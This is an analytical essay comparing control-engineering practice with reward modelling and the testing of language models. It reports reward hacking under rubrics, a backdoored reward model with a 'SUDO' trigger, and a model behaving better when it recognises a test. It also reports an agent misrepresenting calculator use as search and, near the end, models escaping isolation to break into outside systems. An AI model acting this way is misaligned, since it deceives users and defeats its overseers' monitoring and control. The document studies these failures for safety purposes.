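The penalty fails because making a rare response slightly less rare adds very little KL. Suppose the reference model produces a response that the reward model overrates by 100 points once in 10,000 times. A policy that produces it once in 100 times gains about 1 point of average reward, with a KL of 0.04. The table gives the KL needed to gain 1 point from errors of different sizes under two error distributions. In the heavy-tailed distribution, an error of at least t has probability 1/t². The other is a normal distribution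 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Size of the error | KL with heavy-tailed errors | KL with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 500 |

When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain more reward at a lower KL by producing rarer outputs with larger errors, so no fixed β is high enough to prevent this. The resulting model gives almost the same answers as the reference model, apart from an occasional bad one with an enormous score, and is no better on average. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β can raise true quality as far as desired.

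Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light ones. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. Results from two small reward models don't show whether others have heavy tails, and the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, though the reward can still be wrong below the cap.

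### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model can also rank every pair of responses correctly and still be hard to learn from. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the language model's average and less likely if it scores below, in proportion to the difference. If the likely responses score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, training changes their probabilities very slowly, even if their order is correct.

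Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the model's own responses. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, all normalised to the same scale. An existing reward model defined true quality.

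| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True quality | 0.256 | 100% |
| True quality, with most gaps between scores reduced | 0.111 | 100% |

The last reward produced much slower progress than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned rewards raised true quality faster than training on true quality itself. This advantage may not last, because true quality levels off sooner with a learned reward and can then fall.

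The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward, since it covers only responses that the model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models differed between language models. Similarly, Jain and colleagues had found that the best cost in simulated driving depended on the planner minimising it.

### Reward hacking in rubric training

Rubrics make some reward errors easier to measure, because a second judge can check each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they examined the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

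| Judge and subject | Newly credited criteria that all three models rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the medical model's score on an independent benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the training reward kept rising. Developers could better judge when to stop by comparing how likely the model was to write the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the three models' scores.

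A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the three models graded with the rubric, they rated the medical model trained with the stronger judge above the original on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric they rated the original higher on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

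*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. In its experiment, training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised coverage, the model's score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, from 26.6 to 32.1. But appropriateness, its score on separate criteria written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

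The team then tried several corrections:

| Change to the training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| New weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that count only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Original model, without training | 54.1 | 26.6 |

A KL penalty with β = 0.04 restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the model close to its starting point, so coverage barely improved. Grouping the criteria worked better than changing their weights because an answer could no longer make up for a missing decision with easy extra points from the same group. But the group scores were still added together, and even the best version scored far below the original model on appropriateness.

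These two studies trained small open models and used other language models as judges, so their percentages may not apply to the largest systems. The effect also varied by subject, and in writing the same kind of training improved appropriateness by 16 points.

### Tuning when part of the cost is learned

A badly chosen weight in the cart's cost produces behaviour that an engineer can see in a simulation, such as too much overshoot. The cost itself is predictable even at distances from the target that no one has tested. When the cart is at rest, the cost of a 10 m position error is always a hundred times that of a 1 m error. A reward network's scores are not predictable in this way for responses unlike its training data. The network may greatly overrate a kind of answer that the reference model almost never writes. Testing on held-out comparisons or sampling the reference model's answers is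 then unlikely to reveal the error, but optimisation can push the language model towards such answers.

But control optimisers also exploit errors in the model of the machine. In the example by Lehtomaki and colleagues, the controller failed when one actuator was 6 percent too weak, yet it would have looked faultless in a simulation with the original model. Engineers find such faults because they know which quantities to vary, such as actuator strength and delay, and can calculate how much variation the controller tolerates.

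Reward developers can try something similar by editing answers and checking how the score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such a test on 300 clinical cases before any training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. The reward therefore created an incentive to pad answers. However, the researchers chose edits that resembled what trained models had already done, whereas someone testing a new reward has to guess which edits to try.

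The alternative is to correct the reward model's errors after optimisation exposes them. Developers collect judgements of the trained model's new responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again, as Dai and colleagues did in three rounds of Safe RLHF. This resembles the engineer's tuning loop. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Under these assumptions, dividing a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. They had not tested this, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

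Rubrics can change during training too. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the rubric in response to the model's answers, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead presents a way to repair faulty rubrics before training.

Each round of the engineer's loop takes seconds of computing, whereas a round of reward retraining needs new judgements and another training run. The judgements also have to be more accurate than the reward they correct. If raters tend to prefer confident answers regardless of whether the answers are right, each round of new labels will repeat that mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this source of error, because it defined quality as the gold model's score.

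## Testing reward models and the models trained on them

Before approving a flight controller, aircraft makers test it against criteria, such as stability margins, that its cost function does not include. Language-model developers can run similar tests on the reward model before using it for training, and on the language model afterwards.

### Accuracy on new comparisons

The quickest test of a reward model is to count how often it ranks answers correctly on comparisons left out of its training. RewardBench 2, a widely used test set, covers factuality, instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and handling ties. On most of its questions, the reward model must score one good answer above three worse ones, so random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time.

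A reward model that scores well on one test set may score poorly on another. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 87.0 percent on RewardBench 2. The model agreed with the raters on only 61.9 percent of 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. On pairs built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it chose the labelled winner 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

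The labels may explain part of the gap. Raters in the Safe RLHF project often disagreed about safety, and if Anthropic's raters did too, even a perfect reward model would often fail to match their labels. For TruthfulQA, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers determined which answers lost, so some losing answers may be true but worded differently from the references.

Accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well a reward model will train a language model. Razin and colleagues found that a language model can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward.

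### Probing for separate qualities

A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation h, and then computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. You can't tell from the reward alone whether an answer scored well for being correct or for being short. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the representation itself. Its benchmark, MRMBench, freezes the reward model and trains a simple classifier to predict from h how people labelled each answer for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An easy version has two labels for each quality and a hard version has three.

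No reward model did well on all six qualities. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for three of the sixteen models.

| Reward model | Harmlessness, 2 labels | Harmlessness, 3 labels | Correctness, 2 labels | Complexity, 2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 87.3% | 72.6% | 91.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 90.9% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% | 90.9% |

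Some of these figures look better than they are. RM-Gemma-2B's harmlessness scores on the easy and hard versions add up to exactly 100. This would happen if 54.5 percent of the test answers were harmful and the classifier labeled every answer harmful in the easy version and harmless in the hard one. Five different reward models score exactly 90.9 percent on complexity, which suggests that about 91 percent of those answers carry the same label. RM-Gemma-2B may therefore share the top score for correctness without having learned anything about it.

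Huo and colleagues also checked whether scores on the hard version predict how well a language model performs after training with a reward model. They built ten reward models, used each to train a copy of the same language model, and compared each copy with the untuned original. For every quality, the correlation between the benchmark score and the trained model's win rate exceeded 0.8. But the ten reward models came from only two base models and five amounts of training data. Any measure that improves with more data and a larger base model would correlate with the win rate, so the experiment doesn't show that MRMBench can be used to choose between reward models of different kinds.

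The same representations can help during training. Huo and colleagues grouped labelled examples into clusters and discarded any training sample that lay far from every cluster, assuming its reward was unreliable. The trained model's win rate was 62.5 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for standard training and 54.3 percent when they discarded the same number of samples at random.

### How small an edit reverses a ranking

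Neither benchmark measures how far an answer can change before the reward model's judgement fails, which would be the equivalent of a controller's stability margin. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closest, by starting from pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and searching for edits that reverse the ranking but keep the meaning.

The paraphrasing test calculates which five tokens in each answer most affect the difference in reward. GPT-4o then rewrites the text at those tokens, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The test repeats this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the ranking reverses. A simpler test adds a warning such as "this response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and a recommendation to the worse one. The table gives the results on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

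| Reward model | Correct before editing | Correct rankings reversed by paraphrase | Correct rankings reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

For the model in the first row, only 37 percent of all pairs were ranked correctly both before and after the paraphrase search.

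Not all of these reversals are clear mistakes. In one published example, the better reply to someone who drinks to feel good is reworded as "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", and a careful rater might well mark it down for its tone. Adding a false warning to the end of a correct answer also makes the answer worse. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often the reward models were wrong. Still, a reward that rises because an answer contains self-praise is an obvious target for optimisation.

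Researchers had poisoned the training data of the model in the last row of the table so that adding the word "SUDO" to a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word reversed 92.5 percent of the model's correct rankings. Yet the model looks the most accurate and the most stable of the four in tests that use only paraphrases and added phrases, so such tests can miss this kind of flaw.

The paper also trains a small correction to the reward, using examples of the edits. For the first model in the table, the correction restored 81.3 percent of the rankings reversed by added phrases, but only 20.5 percent of those reversed by paraphrases. The model's RewardBench 2 score barely changed, from 87.0 percent to 86.4 and 87.1, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would hardly notice whether a sentence of self-praise could reverse a ranking.

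### What a guaranteed margin would need

One reversal proves that a ranking is fragile, but 15 attempts without a reversal are only weak evidence that it is robust. LQR's gain margin is a stronger guarantee because a proof covers every actuator strength within a defined range.

A similar guarantee is easy to state for a reward model's last step. Let the reward be w·h, where w is a fixed list of weights, and let two answers differ in reward by D. If an edit moves each answer's representation by a distance of at most ε, each reward changes by at most ε times the length of w. No such edit can reverse the ranking as long as

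2ε‖w‖ < D

If D = 1 and w has length 0.5, the ranking survives every movement shorter than 1.

The inequality is hard to use because developers care about changes in wording, not distances between representations. They would need to know how far any acceptable paraphrase can move h, which depends on every layer of the network. They would also have to define an acceptable paraphrase, and people disagree about that.

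If the set of edits is small enough, it is possible to check every case. Suppose two answers each contain ten words that have one permitted synonym. Each answer then has 1,024 versions. The reward model scores each answer separately, so 2,048 scores are enough to find the better answer's lowest score and the worse answer's highest. With thirty such words, each answer has more than a billion versions.

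Random sampling takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. If 300 randomly chosen edits cause no reversal, a developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all such edits would. That is reassuring if edits arise by chance, but reinforcement learning reinforces outputs that the reward model overrates, so it could lead the language model to the rare edits that do cause reversals.

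For a trained language model, the counterpart of a stability margin would be a limit on how much its behaviour could change if the reward were slightly wrong. Even a complete guarantee for pairs of answers would not provide that limit. To measure it directly, developers would have to train the model again with altered rewards.

### Keeping the final test out of training

Developers also test the trained language model, and they have to keep the test separate from the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) gives direct evidence for this from experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model on cases like those in one test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it instead to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which is quite a different task from the test, reduced its own misbehaviour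 on the test to about zero. Without the audits, a developer could have mistaken the first improvement for a general one.

Control engineers can worry less about tuning to a test. If a cart must settle within 2 s, an engineer can adjust the weights in the objective until it does, because that is the requirement itself. A set of fictional dilemmas only samples the situations in which a model should behave well, so after the model is trained on similar cases, its score no longer indicates how it behaves in other situations.

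Audits can lose their independence through model selection, even if no one trains on them. Suppose a developer audits 20 equally good models, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will be about 1.9 points above the average, so a developer who picks that model and reports its score will overstate its quality. A fresh audit of the chosen model would avoid this.

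### Tests that a model can recognise

An aircraft behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may behave differently if the prompt contains signs of a test. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes a case where the effect of test awareness is hard to separate from real improvement. Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model against one type of covert action, then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations. The rate fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent, which looks like much broader success than the narrow training in *Teaching Claude Why* achieved. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, and the researchers think greater awareness of testing probably caused part of the improvement. That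 rise is small compared with the fall in covert actions, though a model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Changing the model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, the safety report published with a model. When Anthropic suppressed an internal representation linked to recognising a test, misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so the rise was probably not just a result of disturbing the model.

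### Forecasting behaviour by simulating a deployment

Control engineers use equations to simulate a machine before they build it. Developers have no equations for how millions of people will use a language model, but they have records of how people used the previous one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last reply from recent conversations and has the new model write a replacement. Language-model graders then count how many of the new replies contain misbehavior.

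In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked such forecasts against what happened after release. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though the forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release.

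The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes that both methods could forecast. The older method, which relies on prompts that had previously caused trouble, got the direction right for 7.

The assumption that nothing would change was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Developers most need to know about large changes, and simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

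The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools respond. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

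Simulated conversations also show few signs of being tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

This is a partly validated simulator, but only for single replies and for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Engineers find rare failures by searching for the worst combination of conditions, as Weiser and Kier did for their solar aircraft, and OpenAI still uses adversarial testing to find them. Agreement between forecast and outcome also doesn't show that the graders are right, because the same graders produced both.

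A forecast also doesn't determine what failure rate is acceptable. Anyone can check a requirement such as the limit on the pitch rate of Tewari's bomber. "The model should be honest" has no such limit, so developers break it into categories, write a grading instruction for each and decide how many failures to tolerate. They can't be sure that the list of categories is complete. Automated auditing of simulated conversations helps find missing categories, and it would have found calculator hacking before users encountered it in GPT-5.1.

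### Staged review and safety cases

The closest counterpart to flight clearance is a review that a model must pass before it gets more users or more access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how the protection changes from stage to stage.

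| Stage | Use | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

A safety review covers both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests how well it behaves and how easily others can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and others replay recorded coding sessions. Before public release, the company runs more tests and re-examines warnings from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

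This resembles clearing an aircraft for part of its flight envelope, but the standard of proof is less settled. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Developers also have no number for a language model comparable to the margins NASA can set for a rocket controller.

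The judge is also less independent than an aviation authority. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

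That breach also shows the risk of basing a safeguard's strength on an estimate of the model's abilities. During a security test in July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, the new monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

### What broad testing and gradual release can add

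Developers can reply that no single test has to do everything. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short. One method may reveal an error in another, provided they don't all depend on the same graders or miss the same kinds of behaviour.

Gradual release adds evidence from actual use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes learning from repeated deployment as one of the company's principles, and NASA likewise counts a rocket's successful flights in its favor. Experience with one model can be a useful guide to the next. In the deployment forecasts, it was hard to improve on the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. But a rocket's flight record applies to the same design, whereas a new language model may behave differently in the ways its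 developers most need to predict.

Gradual release also can't prevent harm that happens before release. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a fault in its isolated network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
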